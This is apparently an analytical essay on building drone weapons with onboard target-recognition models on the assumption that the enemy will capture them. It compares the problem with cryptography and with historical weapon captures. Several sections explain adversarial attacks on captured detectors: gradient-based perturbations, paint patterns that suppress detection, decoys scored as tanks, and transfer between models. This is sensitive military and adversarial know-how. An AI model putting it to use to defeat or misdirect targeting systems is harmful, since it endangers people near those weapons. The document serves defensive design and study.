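# Designing AI-enabled weapons on the assumption that their models will be captured

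## What does it mean to design a weapon for capture?

Designing a weapon for capture means assuming from the start that the enemy will recover an intact copy and take it apart, and building the rest of the fleet so that it stays useful afterwards. Cryptographers have made this assumption for well over a century. It is less familiar to makers of weapons that carry machine-learning models, such as attack drones with terminal guidance (onboard software that steers a weapon over the last part of its flight) or automatic target recognition (software that finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data). These weapons have to fly over enemy ground, and the enemy collects those that crash without exploding or come down after losing their radio link.

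An army gives away very little when it loses a rifle. Losing a model is worse, because every drone in the same batch may carry an identical copy, and whatever the enemy learns from one copy then applies to all the others.

### The machine and the key

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), went through the ciphers that European armies used or recommended and found most of them easy to break. A few people who want to exchange letters for a short time can make do with almost any ingenious scheme, he thought. A cipher that has to serve all the commanders of an army, for an unlimited time, must meet six requirements:

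1. It must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it whenever they like.
4. It must suit the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to work it alone.
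6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second requirement and part of the third make up what people now call Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a key that is easy to change. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, a preface to an English reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that readers often forget the part about replacing the key. For weapons, being able to replace the key matters at least as much as the rest of the principle, because a secret that nobody can replace protects the fleet only until the enemy captures one weapon.

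Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for the second requirement. He was referring to the secrecy of the material part of a system (tables, code dictionaries, mechanical devices), not of the key. If too many people hold such things, any engagement in which one of them takes part can compromise the whole system, even without a traitor. An army with a secret cipher therefore dared give it only to its commanders-in-chief, which defeated much of the purpose. Much the same reasoning applies to drones, because an army that sends more copies forward will lose one sooner.

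Kerckhoffs thought a cipher should resist for longer than the three or four hours that orders in the field matter. Some of his contemporaries thought this asked too much, since an army could change its keys. He conceded that their argument sounded right, but a besieged commander's message to the army coming to relieve him stays sensitive for longer than a day. And once the enemy has broken one message, it can read every other message in the same key. He considered the freedom to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on throughout a long campaign. The same dispute arises over captured drones, where the questions are how fast the enemy can field a countermeasure and whether a busy army will load the new software in time.

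In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon built the second requirement into his mathematics by assuming that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a user must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually, even if codebreakers often do not know what system they face.

Shannon pictured a cipher as a machine with controls. Letters go in, other letters come out, and the setting of the controls is the key. The message M becomes the cryptogram E = T<sub>i</sub>M, where i is the setting. The enemy knows every transformation T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, … the machine can perform and how likely each one is, but not which setting the sender chose. The secrecy depends entirely on the sender having more than one setting to choose from. A machine with one fixed setting offers no secrecy,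 because anyone who has the machine can run it backwards.

Suppose an army issues a cipher machine with five wheels, each with 26 positions. The wheels and the wiring are the system. The day's wheel positions are the key, one of 26<sup>5</sup>, or about 11.9 million. On Monday the enemy overruns a signals post and takes a machine still set to Monday's key. It can now read Monday's traffic, including messages it recorded before the capture. At midnight every other post turns its wheels to Tuesday's positions. The enemy still has a working machine, but it cannot read new traffic unless it finds the new setting.

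A computer could try 11.9 million settings in moments, so real keys are far longer. A large number of possible keys is not enough by itself. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, roughly 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of an intercepted English message are enough, in principle, to identify the right one. With a sound cipher, the army survives the loss of a machine because changing the setting takes almost no effort and knowing one day's setting does not help the enemy find the next day's.

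Designing a weapon for capture doesn't require publishing its design. An army can classify its drone software and still plan as though the enemy had a copy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that a well-built system may be harder to attack when its owner also hides how it works. Security through obscurity is the mistake of making secrecy the main protection.

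### What the drone carries

A cipher machine comes apart neatly into system and key. A machine-learning model does not, and it helps to follow one picture through it.

A drone might use a camera and a neural network to find military vehicles. Each frame first goes through input processing, which might crop it, shrink it to a fixed size and rescale the brightness. The result then enters the network. The network's architecture is the number and kind of its layers and the order in which they connect. Its weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that it learned in training. Together, the architecture and weights determine what the network does. The network outputs boxes around parts of the picture, each with a score for every target class, such as tank, truck and missile launcher. Finally, the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, a box with a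 tank score of 0.83 goes on to the guidance software, and a box whose highest score is 0.55 is discarded.

The fielded model is all of this together, as stored in the memory of a weapon in use. The pieces are much less useful separately. Someone who has the weights but not the input processing may get meaningless output, and someone who lacks the threshold does not know how far a score must fall before the drone drops the target. An engineer can get all the pieces from a captured drone if its memory is readable.

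The training data, by contrast, can stay at home. The developers trained the network on a large collection of pictures in which people had marked the vehicles, repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. In flight, the drone does not need those pictures, the training software, or the test records that show where the model does badly. Nobody can open the weights file and look through the photographs. An enemy who captures the drone therefore gets a finished model, while the army keeps the means of making another. The separation is imperfect, because the class list alone reveals what the army is hunting.

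How much of the system the drone must carry depends on the design. If the drone must finish its attack after the radio link drops, everything from the input processing to the threshold has to be on board. If it sends video to a ground station that runs the model, the enemy recovers a camera and a radio. It is much less obvious than it was for the cipher machine which onboard part could serve the same purpose as the wheel setting, and whether the weights could.

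### How an enemy fools a detector

The best-studied use of a stolen model is to make adversarial examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, define these as inputs that an adversary has designed to force a machine-learning system into error. Researchers usually begin with an image x that the model f labels correctly as y, and look for an altered image x′ such that

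D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

D measures how much the two images differ, often as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the largest difference the rules allow.

A toy detector shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. If each pixel with a positive weight gets 0.02 darker and each pixel with a negative weight gets 0.02 brighter, each change lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average, but together they lower it by 2. Random changes of the same size would largely cancel out.

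Real networks are more complex than a weighted sum, but the same attack works on them. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a paper on blocking such attacks, describes the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel and then changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. An attacker who has the weights can do this calculation exactly; otherwise they have to estimate it by trial or work on a substitute network.

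If army A fields the drone and army B recovers one, B's engineers can photograph their own tank, run the photographs through the captured detector, and search for a paint pattern that lowers the score from 0.83 to below 0.6. If the pattern works, drones from that batch will fly past the tank. B could also look for markings that make a plywood shape score as a tank, so that A wastes its drones on plywood. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack targeted because it seeks one particular wrong answer rather than any mistake.

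Painting a tank gives B less control than editing an image would, because B cannot set the pixel values in A's camera and its pattern has to work at many angles and distances, through dust and in evening light. Most laboratory work requires the change to be small, but B can alter the paint as much as it likes, however odd the result looks to a human observer, as long as the tank can still drive and shoot. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malicious software, which has to keep working while it evades the detector but need not stay close to the original.

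B's method depends on what it managed to read off the drone. In a white-box attack, it knows the whole model and computes the pattern directly. In a grey-box attack, it knows part of the model, for example the architecture and the class list but not the encrypted weights. In a black-box attack, it can only observe the model's behaviour, so it holds pictures in front of a working drone's camera and watches whether the guidance locks on. These categories are not strict, and Carlini and colleagues don't use the term "grey-box", instead treating partial knowledge as degrees of black-box access. They advise defenders to test against the white-box attacker, because a defence that holds against full knowledge also holds against less, while the reverse is not true. They take this from Kerckhoffs and, like him, allow a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and that an attacker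 cannot extract it by querying the system.

Training a new model may not protect A after the capture in the way that turning the wheels protected the signals posts, because an attack made against one model often works on another. This transfer is easiest between exact copies. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an attacker who cannot experiment on the security camera in a bank vault, but can buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network and practise on that. In the same way, an enemy who captures one drone can use it to practise attacks on others from the same production line.

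Attacks developed on one model can also work on models that are not copies of it. Shumailov and colleagues attacked one of two networks that had the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights to sort small photographs into ten everyday classes. The second network classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.2 per cent on pictures altered to fool the first, with no pixel changed by more than about 2 per cent of its range, and to 15.0 per cent under a stronger attack that made larger changes. An attack that searched for very small changes, just enough to fool the first network, barely transferred and left the second at 88.2 per cent.

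These images were digitally altered thumbnails, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for vehicles seen from the air. I still expect the direction to matter for B, because larger changes transferred better and paint can change a tank's appearance a lot.

 

If A retrains a model with the same architecture on the same pictures, the new model may share blind spots with the one B captured. A cipher machine's wheel positions, by contrast, were chosen independently each day.

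### The day after

A designer can test a design by supposing that the enemy recovered one drone last night, undamaged, with readable memory and a chip that still runs. This morning the army has thousands more with the same model, in depots and in the air, and the designer has to decide what should still work.

Designing a weapon for capture means deciding, before it is first used, which functions must hold against an enemy who knows the whole model, which may fail and for how long, and what the army will be able to change in the meantime. When a cipher machine is captured, its users can restore security by changing the key. A drone's functions have to be considered one by one. Ordinary cryptographic keys can protect the radio link, and if each drone has its own, the loss of one need not expose the others. Target recognition is harder to protect. An army might accept that its drones will miss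 some tanks for a week, if it has a sufficiently different model ready to load. It should accept far less risk that the enemy will find markings that cause the drones to attack ambulances or the army's own vehicles.

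## What did earlier captured weapons cost their makers?

An enemy who captures a weapon may copy it, find a way to counter it, or use it to read secrets that the weapon protected. In past wars, some of these losses came much faster than others. Copies of a missile and a drone took about two years or longer to appear, while Germany took about seven months to field a receiver against a British radar it had captured. When North Korea seized a ship full of American cipher machines, the machines alone posed almost no threat to future messages, and the real harm came through a spy who was selling the keys. A better design would have prevented only some of these losses.

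### Copying the weapon

In 1958 Taiwan's F-86 Sabre pilots often could not get within gun range of Communist China's MiG-17s, which flew higher and faster. The United States rushed them the AIM-9B Sidewinder, a small missile that steers towards engine heat, according to TWZ's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*. That September one lodged in a MiG-17's fuselage without exploding. Chinese engineers took it apart and went to the Soviets, who had never seen such a small and refined gyroscope, EurAsian Times reports. According to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024), Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer at the Soviet missile bureau Vympel, later called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

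The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, though some histories give 1961, so the copying took two to three years. The air forces of the Warsaw Pact, Cuba, Vietnam, India and Pakistan received it, and China later copied the K-13.

Air & Space Magazine reports instead that the Soviets worked from stolen plans, which they followed so closely that the K-13 shared the Sidewinder's part numbers. The shared numbers don't prove this, because an engineer could also have read them off the captured missile, and the Soviets may well have had both the plans and the missile. In 1967, Soviet agents stole a complete Sidewinder from Neuburg air base in West Germany and sent it to Moscow by air freight, but that theft came far too late to explain the K-13.

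Designing for capture could not have kept the gyroscope secret, because the missile needed it to fly, but it would have changed the planning. American planners could have assumed that the Soviet Union would have an equivalent missile about two years after the original entered combat, and scheduled a successor and protection for their own aircraft accordingly.

The RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, is a less clear case. *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden*, in Air & Space Magazine, describes how one came down mostly intact in Iran in December 2011. *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*, from The Iran Primer, says the United States has never confirmed whether it malfunctioned or Iran brought it down. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the air force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said his people had got into the aircraft's software and hard disks. As proof, he offered details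 of its past flights, including a claim that it had watched Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan.

This was weak proof, since the press had already linked the aircraft to the bin Laden operation. *Iran Claims to Have Decoded All Data from Captured ScanEagle and RQ-170*, a post on the American blog emptywheel, found that Iran's description of the missions conflicted with widely published American accounts. Iran's story about a ScanEagle, a smaller drone it had also captured, fitted that drone's normal use much better, but anyone who knew what a ScanEagle was for could have guessed as much. Neither story shows whether Iran read the RQ-170's memory.

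In November 2014, just under three years after the capture, Iran claimed the first flight of its RQ-170 copy (AIN, *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone*, 2014). An Iranian defence analyst cited by The Aviationist (2026) listed a family of copies: the Shahed-161 at 40 per cent of the original's size, the Shahed-191 at 60 per cent, the Shahed-171 at full size, and two more small versions with piston engines. USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* quoted industry sources who dismissed Iran's copies as cheap mockups. That was too harsh for the family as a whole, because Israel shot down one of these drones in Israeli airspace in 2018.

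Most of what Iran demonstrably copied was the shape. A 40 per cent scale model with a piston engine cannot contain the original's jet engine or full-size sensors. Stealth also depends on materials and on how precisely the edges and joints are finished, and photographs reveal little about either. No public evidence shows that Iran reproduced the coatings, sensors or software.

Designing the RQ-170 for capture could have protected its data. A reconnaissance drone does not need records of earlier flights to fly a new mission, so its designers can have it erase them or never store them. It is not publicly known whether the RQ-170's designers did either.

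The United States has itself since copied the Shahed-136, a cheap Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia builds the Shahed-136 in large numbers for use against Ukraine. The US military obtained one and reverse-engineered it, an American official told TWZ (*U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran*). It reportedly came from Ukrainian forces, according to FlightGlobal. The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes the US copy, called LUCAS, and first showed it in July 2025. US forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran (DroneXL, 2026).

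The date the Americans got their Shahed is not public, so the time can only be measured from the start of the LUCAS project. LUCAS went from concept to development in 18 months and costs an estimated $35,000 to $40,000 apiece, according to SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone*. Going from concept to combat took between a year and a half and a little over two years, depending on how much of those 18 months came before the unveiling.

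In *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, Parsch (2025) says the drone is most likely an armed version of the company's FLM 136, a target drone that imitates the Shahed so that air-defence crews can practise against it. If so, a drone designed to help the Americans counter the Shahed also helped them copy it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US forces in the region, said of a captured Iranian drone, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America" (EurAsian Times, *U.S. "Indispensable" Drones Give Iran a Taste of Its Own Medicine*, 2026). His remark suggests that the Americans wanted the cheap airframe and were happy to supply their own electronics. Iran could hardly have prevented this through better design, because a simple delta-shaped airframe has few secrets to protect. LUCAS, the American drone based on it, can also be captured and studied. Sandboxx reports that Russian commentators were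 soon discussing its satellite terminal after seeing pictures of a recovered one. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was planning mass production by mid-March.

Much of the delay in these cases came from having to manufacture the copy. A machine-learning model is a file, so an enemy who can read a captured drone's memory immediately has an exact copy of the model, though the copy still needs a suitable camera and processor.

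### Countering the weapon

Early in the Second World War, a British investigation found that only one bomber in five was dropping its bombs within five miles of the target. H2S, a radar carried in the bomber, was meant to help by showing the crew an image of the ground through darkness and cloud. On 3 February 1943, within days of the radar's first operational use, a Stirling bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam.

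German engineers recovered the set and called it the Rotterdam apparatus. Germany had been closing down its own work on radar at such short wavelengths, but now reversed that decision. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) reports that Germany set up a committee with far-reaching powers within two weeks. The committee first met on 22 February, 19 days after the crash. In September, about seven months after the capture, Germany introduced Naxos, a receiver that picked up the transmissions of such radars. One version let night fighters home in on bombers using H2S, and another warned submarines of approaching aircraft that carried a similar radar.

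Naxos worked because a radar has to transmit. The pulse weakens on its way to the target, and the echo weakens again on its way back. With a small target, doubling the distance cuts the pulse reaching the target to a quarter of its strength and the returning echo to a sixteenth. A receiver at the target can therefore detect the radar from much further away than the radar can detect the target, provided that the receiver covers the right wavelength. Germany's previous receiver did not cover the wavelength of H2S, about 9 centimetres. The Germans learned that wavelength from the wreck, and every H2S set of that type used it.

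It is uncertain how much of the seven months the Germans owed to the wreck. Bernard Lovell, who led the development of H2S, recalled for Web of Stories a post-war dinner with Hackenberg, a German radio astronomer who had gone to collect the pieces as a young man at the electronics firm Telefunken. When Lovell asked whether the find had surprised him, Hackenberg said, "Not particularly." Aircrew Remembered also warns that post-war accounts of the air war oversimplify it. Bombers were transmitting over Germany night after night, so German engineers would probably have found the signal eventually without a crash. The wreck showed them what to listen for, gave the work priority, and provided a radar to copy, which they developed into their own set, Berlin.

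If the British had designed their H2S radar on the assumption that it would be captured, they would have assumed from the first raid that Germany knew its wavelength. Crews could have kept the set switched off except when they needed to fix their position, and engineers could have worked on a second wavelength before Germany introduced its Naxos detector. The Germans would still have learned as much from the wreck, but what they learned would have been less useful. Drones that all carry the same model have a similar problem, because an enemy who finds the model's blind spots in one captured drone can exploit them in the rest.

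### Reading the secrets

On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship with ten cipher machines on board. The seizure tested the assumption that the enemy knows the system. The US National Security Agency, which was responsible for the machines, reconstructed the loss in its *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969). The crew had about 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. They smashed circuit boards with hammers and a fire axe, but threw none of the machines overboard. The North Koreans were already on the ship when the crew got to the second of two KW-7s, which enciphered teletype messages. The crew could not find a sledgehammer, so they threw its circuit boards against a wall. One crewman thought the machine could run again with a new plug board.

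Four of the ten machines should not have been aboard, since the ship did not carry the keys to use them. It did still have the keys for November and December 1967, although Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. The Navy had mailed a list authorising the destruction, but the post office returned it as undeliverable. NSA thought that the Soviet Union, if it had obtained the keys, might be able to read any American messages it had recorded from those two months.

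The navy could still protect new messages. On 24 January it received orders to stop using the compromised keys for its main cipher systems, and by 1 March, 38 days after the seizure, it had replaced all the reserve keys the ship had carried for later months. NSA's final review, *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), put the threat to future communications from the loss of the machines at zero, because American cipher machines were built to withstand an enemy who knew how they worked. The KW-7's designers had expected front-line units to lose some of the machines, according to Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo*, which directly links the machine to Kerckhoffs's principle. The ship's technicians gave North Korean interrogators detailed explanations, but NSA estimated that these saved the North Koreans only three to six months of analysis.

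The final review also included a warning that detailed knowledge of the machines would make it much easier to exploit keys an enemy had obtained by spying. The Soviet Union was already obtaining them. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and offered to sell secrets. He handed over a list of KW-7 keys in early January 1968, about three weeks before the seizure, according to the historian John Prados in USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). Within two days of the seizure, a North Korean aircraft flew almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow, presumably from the ship. NSA did not know about Walker when it reached its reassuring verdict, as the National Security Archive points out.

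The Soviet Union could read secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, according to CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. It is less clear how much the capture of the Pueblo contributed. Walker claimed that he had supplied mostly out-of-date keys, which Prados says few commentators believe. Crypto Museum notes that American forces had already lost intact KW-7s in Vietnam, which had almost certainly reached the Soviets. If so, the Soviets already had the machine, and gained mainly manuals, spare parts and information from technicians when the ship was captured. Anyone who had recorded messages sent in the captured keys could read them as soon as the captured material arrived. Later messages could be read only once Moscow had both a working machine and a current key, and no date for that is public.

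The KW-7 was designed to stay secure if captured, and that part of the design worked. The navy failed to protect the keys. The Pueblo carried too many of them and its crew had never practised destroying them, while ashore Walker photographed key lists for years without anyone noticing. Changing the keys still limited what he could do. If the machines had relied on a secret that nobody could change, he would have needed to sell it only once. Because each key list covered only a fixed period, the Soviets needed him to keep bringing more, and he said the plan allowed for only two deliveries a year.

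The NSA thought the larger long-term danger was that other countries would copy the American methods and become harder to spy on. North Korea changed its communications security after capturing the USS Pueblo, according to DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, and American officials expected the changes to make its messages harder to intercept.

### Why not keep the weapon at home?

An army can keep a weapon from being captured by not using it where the enemy might recover it. The Allies did this with the proximity fuze, a small radio in the nose of a shell that detects signals reflected from a target and detonates the shell as it passes nearby. US Navy gunners used it against Japanese aircraft from January 1943, and shells that failed to explode sank into the Pacific. In June 1944, gunners began using it over England against V-1 flying bombs. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint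 British and American command, barred its use where the Germans could recover a dud.

According to Kevin Allen, Colonel George Axelson broke the ban on 16 December 1944, the first day of the Battle of the Bulge, when he ordered his gunners to fire the new proximity-fuzed shells before he had permission. In *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, a veteran's recollection, Ross (2013) quotes General Patton's claim that the fuze killed 700 Germans near Echternach on the night of 25 December. Ross believed he had seen it in use several weeks before the battle.

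American air commanders feared that Germany would use such fuzes in its anti-aircraft shells. In February 1945, intelligence officers estimated that Germany would need at least six months to produce copies of a captured fuze, according to Flight Journal. A dud picked up on 16 December 1944 could therefore have led to German fuzes in mid-June at the earliest, after Germany's surrender on 8 May. Holding the fuze back worked because the navy had a good use for it in the meantime and the army released it too late for Germany to copy it in time.

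The policy achieved much less with radar chaff. Chaff consists of foil strips, about half as long as the radar's wavelength, that aircraft drop in bulk to fill the screen with false echoes. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that the RAF held chaff back for fear that the Luftwaffe would copy it, and that the Germans held back theirs for the same reason. Neither side was sure that the other knew the trick, according to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*. The RAF finally used chaff over Hamburg on 24 July 1943.

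The Germans already knew about chaff when the RAF first used it over Hamburg. German scientists had met 18 months earlier, on 19 January 1942, to discuss how to counter it, according to a wartime timetable in Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Düppel considerations*. British bombers flew all those months without chaff. The delay did benefit the British in one way, because the Luftwaffe went without it too. But once the RAF dropped chaff, anyone who picked up a strip of foil could measure it and cut more the same day, so the RAF could expect to be the only side using it only for as long as the Germans chose not to use their own.

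Attack drones have no equivalent of the Pacific. Both sides in Ukraine collect each other's wreckage, and an army uses such drones by the thousand. Suppose the enemy recovers one drone in every thousand with its memory readable, and that each loss is independent of the others. The chance that it recovers at least one is

1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>,

where n is the number of drones flown. After 1,000 flights the chance is 63 per cent, and after 5,000 it is more than 99 per cent. Halving the recovery rate only doubles the number of flights it takes to reach the same risk. An army could still keep one model in reserve for a decisive day, as the Allies did with the fuze, but until then it would have to fight with models that the enemy can capture.

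## Are a model's weights a key, or part of the system the enemy will know?

If the enemy can capture an army's drones, designers should treat the fleet's model weights as part of the system the enemy will know, like the wiring of a cipher machine, and keep something else secret as the key. Weights do resemble a key, because they are a list of numbers that developers can replace by training again. But thousands of drones carry the same list, so the enemy needs to read only one copy to know the weights of the whole fleet.

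### Which secrets survive a capture?

Carlini and colleagues say a secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. A defence that makes fresh random choices for every picture meets both conditions, because an attacker who knows how it makes the choices still can't predict the next one. Adding the same random numbers to every output breaks the second condition, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract it from the output they got to recover those numbers.

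An enemy with a captured drone can do more than query it. It can open the drone and read the memory, so on a weapon the extraction condition has to cover that too. Even a cryptographic key may not survive such treatment, though separate radio keys limit the loss to one drone. For a fleet, then, what matters is whether a secret taken from one drone still protects the others. If the captured drone's memory is readable, the usual candidates compare as follows:

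| Secret | Easy to replace? | Still protects the other drones? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shared by the fleet | Only if the army can retrain, test and reload quickly | No |
| Architecture | No, it takes a new design that runs on the same chip, and retraining | No |
| Training data | No, people must collect and label new pictures | Mostly, because the pictures stay at home |
| Threshold | Yes, it is a single number | No |
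| Target list | No, it follows from the mission | No |
| Cryptographic keys, one per drone | Yes | Yes |

Weights shared across drones fail the extraction condition the first time the enemy recovers a drone whose weights it can read. They can still meet the replacement condition, since training from a new random starting point produces new weights. But the army then has to test the new model and load it onto drones that are already in crates near the front, which takes far longer than changing the key on a cipher machine.

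The threshold is easy to change, but hiding it gains the army little. An enemy who doesn't know whether the drone rejects targets scoring below 0.6 or below 0.5 can look for a paint pattern that pushes the score down to 0.3. Hiding the target list is more useful, but the list is hard to change. An army that is hunting missile launchers can't switch to other targets just because the enemy has read the list.

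Architecture is hard to keep secret even without a capture. According to a RAND report on companies that develop advanced AI, design insights can leak through conversations or a visible screen and are harder to protect than weights. That ranking makes sense for a company whose weights never leave its servers, but on a drone the weights are at least as exposed as the design.

Training data is the most valuable secret an army can realistically keep, but it isn't completely safe. Hall and colleagues warn that releasing even part of a model's weights carries a significant risk of exposing the data it was trained on.

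### What secrecy buys

Armed forces have good reasons to classify their models anyway. Until the first capture, the enemy has to guess what it is facing. A target list reveals what an army most wants to destroy, and a training photograph can show how close a spy or a satellite got. Many states that would like to study the drone will never recover one.

An attacker who lacks the weights also does worse, though perhaps not by much. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tested this with a small network that sorted thumbnail pictures into ten everyday classes and classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker without the weights had to train a substitute network and hope that an attack designed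 against it would also work on the original.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy in this test. The fully informed attacker lowered accuracy by 65 points, and the attacker who knew nothing still lowered it by 55, to not far above the 10 per cent the network would have scored by guessing. When the researchers blurred the pictures used to train the substitute, to imitate an enemy with different cameras, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent.

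These figures may understate the value of secrecy on a battlefield. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a good substitute was easy to train because the pictures in their collection are so alike. An enemy imitating a detector trained on secret aerial photographs would probably have a harder time. It would also have to make the attack work outdoors, where even full knowledge of the model may not be enough. The same researchers designed patterns against three vehicle detectors whose weights they had, and in digital tests the patterns cut detection almost to zero. They then put printed versions on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer make out the patterns clearly, and they stopped working. If an attack barely works with the right weights, small errors in a substitute model could ruin it.

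*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites this research to argue that many academic attacks ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice. That is more reassuring about a surveillance aircraft, which can stay far away, than about an attack drone, which must fly right up to its target.

Zhang and colleagues advise the US military to protect its model weights and training data first, because each missing piece of information forces the enemy to put more resources into its attack. They also advise weighing the drawbacks of hiding details against the benefit, because they found that knowing the details gave the attacker only a minor advantage. For a model on an expendable drone, the training data is much easier to protect than the weights.

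Hiding a model's design delays the enemy, but the delay only helps if the army changes the model before it ends. Suppose that secrecy adds three weeks to the exploitation time, the time from the capture of a weapon to a working countermeasure in the field. The enemy has to start again if the army loads a sufficiently different model within those weeks, but the delay makes little difference if the army keeps the same model for a year. Secrecy is therefore worth having as an extra layer of defence, but an army can't depend mainly on a secret stored in thousands of drones that it expects to lose.

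Cryptographers already combine open testing with secrecy. NIST, the American standards agency, requires entrants in its cipher competitions to publish full descriptions of their ciphers so that outsiders can attack them. Companies then use the results in products whose wider design they may keep secret, as Hall and colleagues point out. An army could do something similar without publishing anything, by giving its own testers the complete model and asking them to defeat it before the first drone flies. The tests would show the army which weaknesses it is relying on secrecy to hide, and if the model held up, classifying it would make the enemy's job harder still.

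### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

Kerckhoffs could tell designers to keep the secret in the key because a cipher's key is separate from its method. Conventional systems usually have a similarly clear line between how they work and the private data they hold, but Hall and colleagues argue that AI blurs this line because a model's behaviour depends on its training data. The weights are both what the army wants to keep secret and the part of the system that recognises a tank.

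A model's weights are awkward to use as a key because they can't be chosen at random. In the earlier example, the sender could pick any of the 11.9 million wheel settings, since all of them would work. Almost any random set of weights would recognise nothing, so the army has to choose among the sets that work, and those may share blind spots.

A classifier's strength is also much harder to estimate than a cipher's. A modern cipher might use a 128-bit key, which has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all. This assumes that nobody finds a shortcut, and cryptographers have sometimes been wrong about that, but it gives them a specific estimate of the attacker's work to debate.

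The equivalent for a classifier would be its error on the worst input that an enemy could construct within some limit, which Carlini and colleagues explain is usually intractable to compute exactly. Average performance is easy to measure with a few hundred or a few thousand pictures, but random testing reveals little about the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, while an enemy with the weights can search for one directly. Even if every attack the testers tried has failed, somebody may still think of a better one. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019, other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be wrong.

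The most important difference between weights and a key is that an approximate copy of the weights may be good enough. A codebreaker who has a 128-digit key with one digit wrong will get nonsense from a sound modern cipher. The least informed attacker in the thumbnail experiment had the wrong architecture, different training pictures and therefore entirely different weights, but still did most of the damage. An article on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Pentagon's research agency DARPA as saying that new attacks need "progressively less knowledge" of the system they target.

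An approximate copy can also remain useful after the army changes its model. Zhang and colleagues considered "shelved models", where the defender splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the others in reserve. If the enemy steals the fielded model, the defender switches to another, and the enemy's copy only resembles the new one.

Splitting the data made each model weaker, though. Three models, each trained on a third of the pictures, scored 10 to 12 per cent against an attacker who did not have their weights. One model trained on all the pictures scored 18 per cent against such an attacker, and 8 per cent once the attacker had its weights. So in this small test, an army that split its data and switched models after a theft would have ended up only two to four points better off than one that did neither, and its models would have been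 weaker before the theft. Zhang and colleagues thought shelving might be advisable only where an attack with stolen weights was very likely. Attack drones fit that description, but an army would do better to collect more pictures than to divide the ones it has.

A captured model still helps the enemy, but the loss differs from that of a cipher key. Someone who steals a key goes from reading nothing to reading everything, whereas someone who captures a drone's weights may already have been able to fool it fairly well, and can now do so more reliably and with less effort. Even an army that hid its weights perfectly would need a model that is hard to fool. It might also add a small secret that it can change easily, such as a keyed alteration of each picture before it reaches the network, though that would have to meet the same two conditions.

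### What official guidance says

*Trustworthy AI & UAS Technology* (2022), a set of slides from the US Department of Energy, warns that an adversary may capture vehicles, weapons and drones that carry AI models, and may use the stolen models and data to craft future attacks. The slides add that one compromised system could compromise any other that shares critical assets such as datasets. If every drone in a fleet carries the same model, capturing one could therefore compromise them all.

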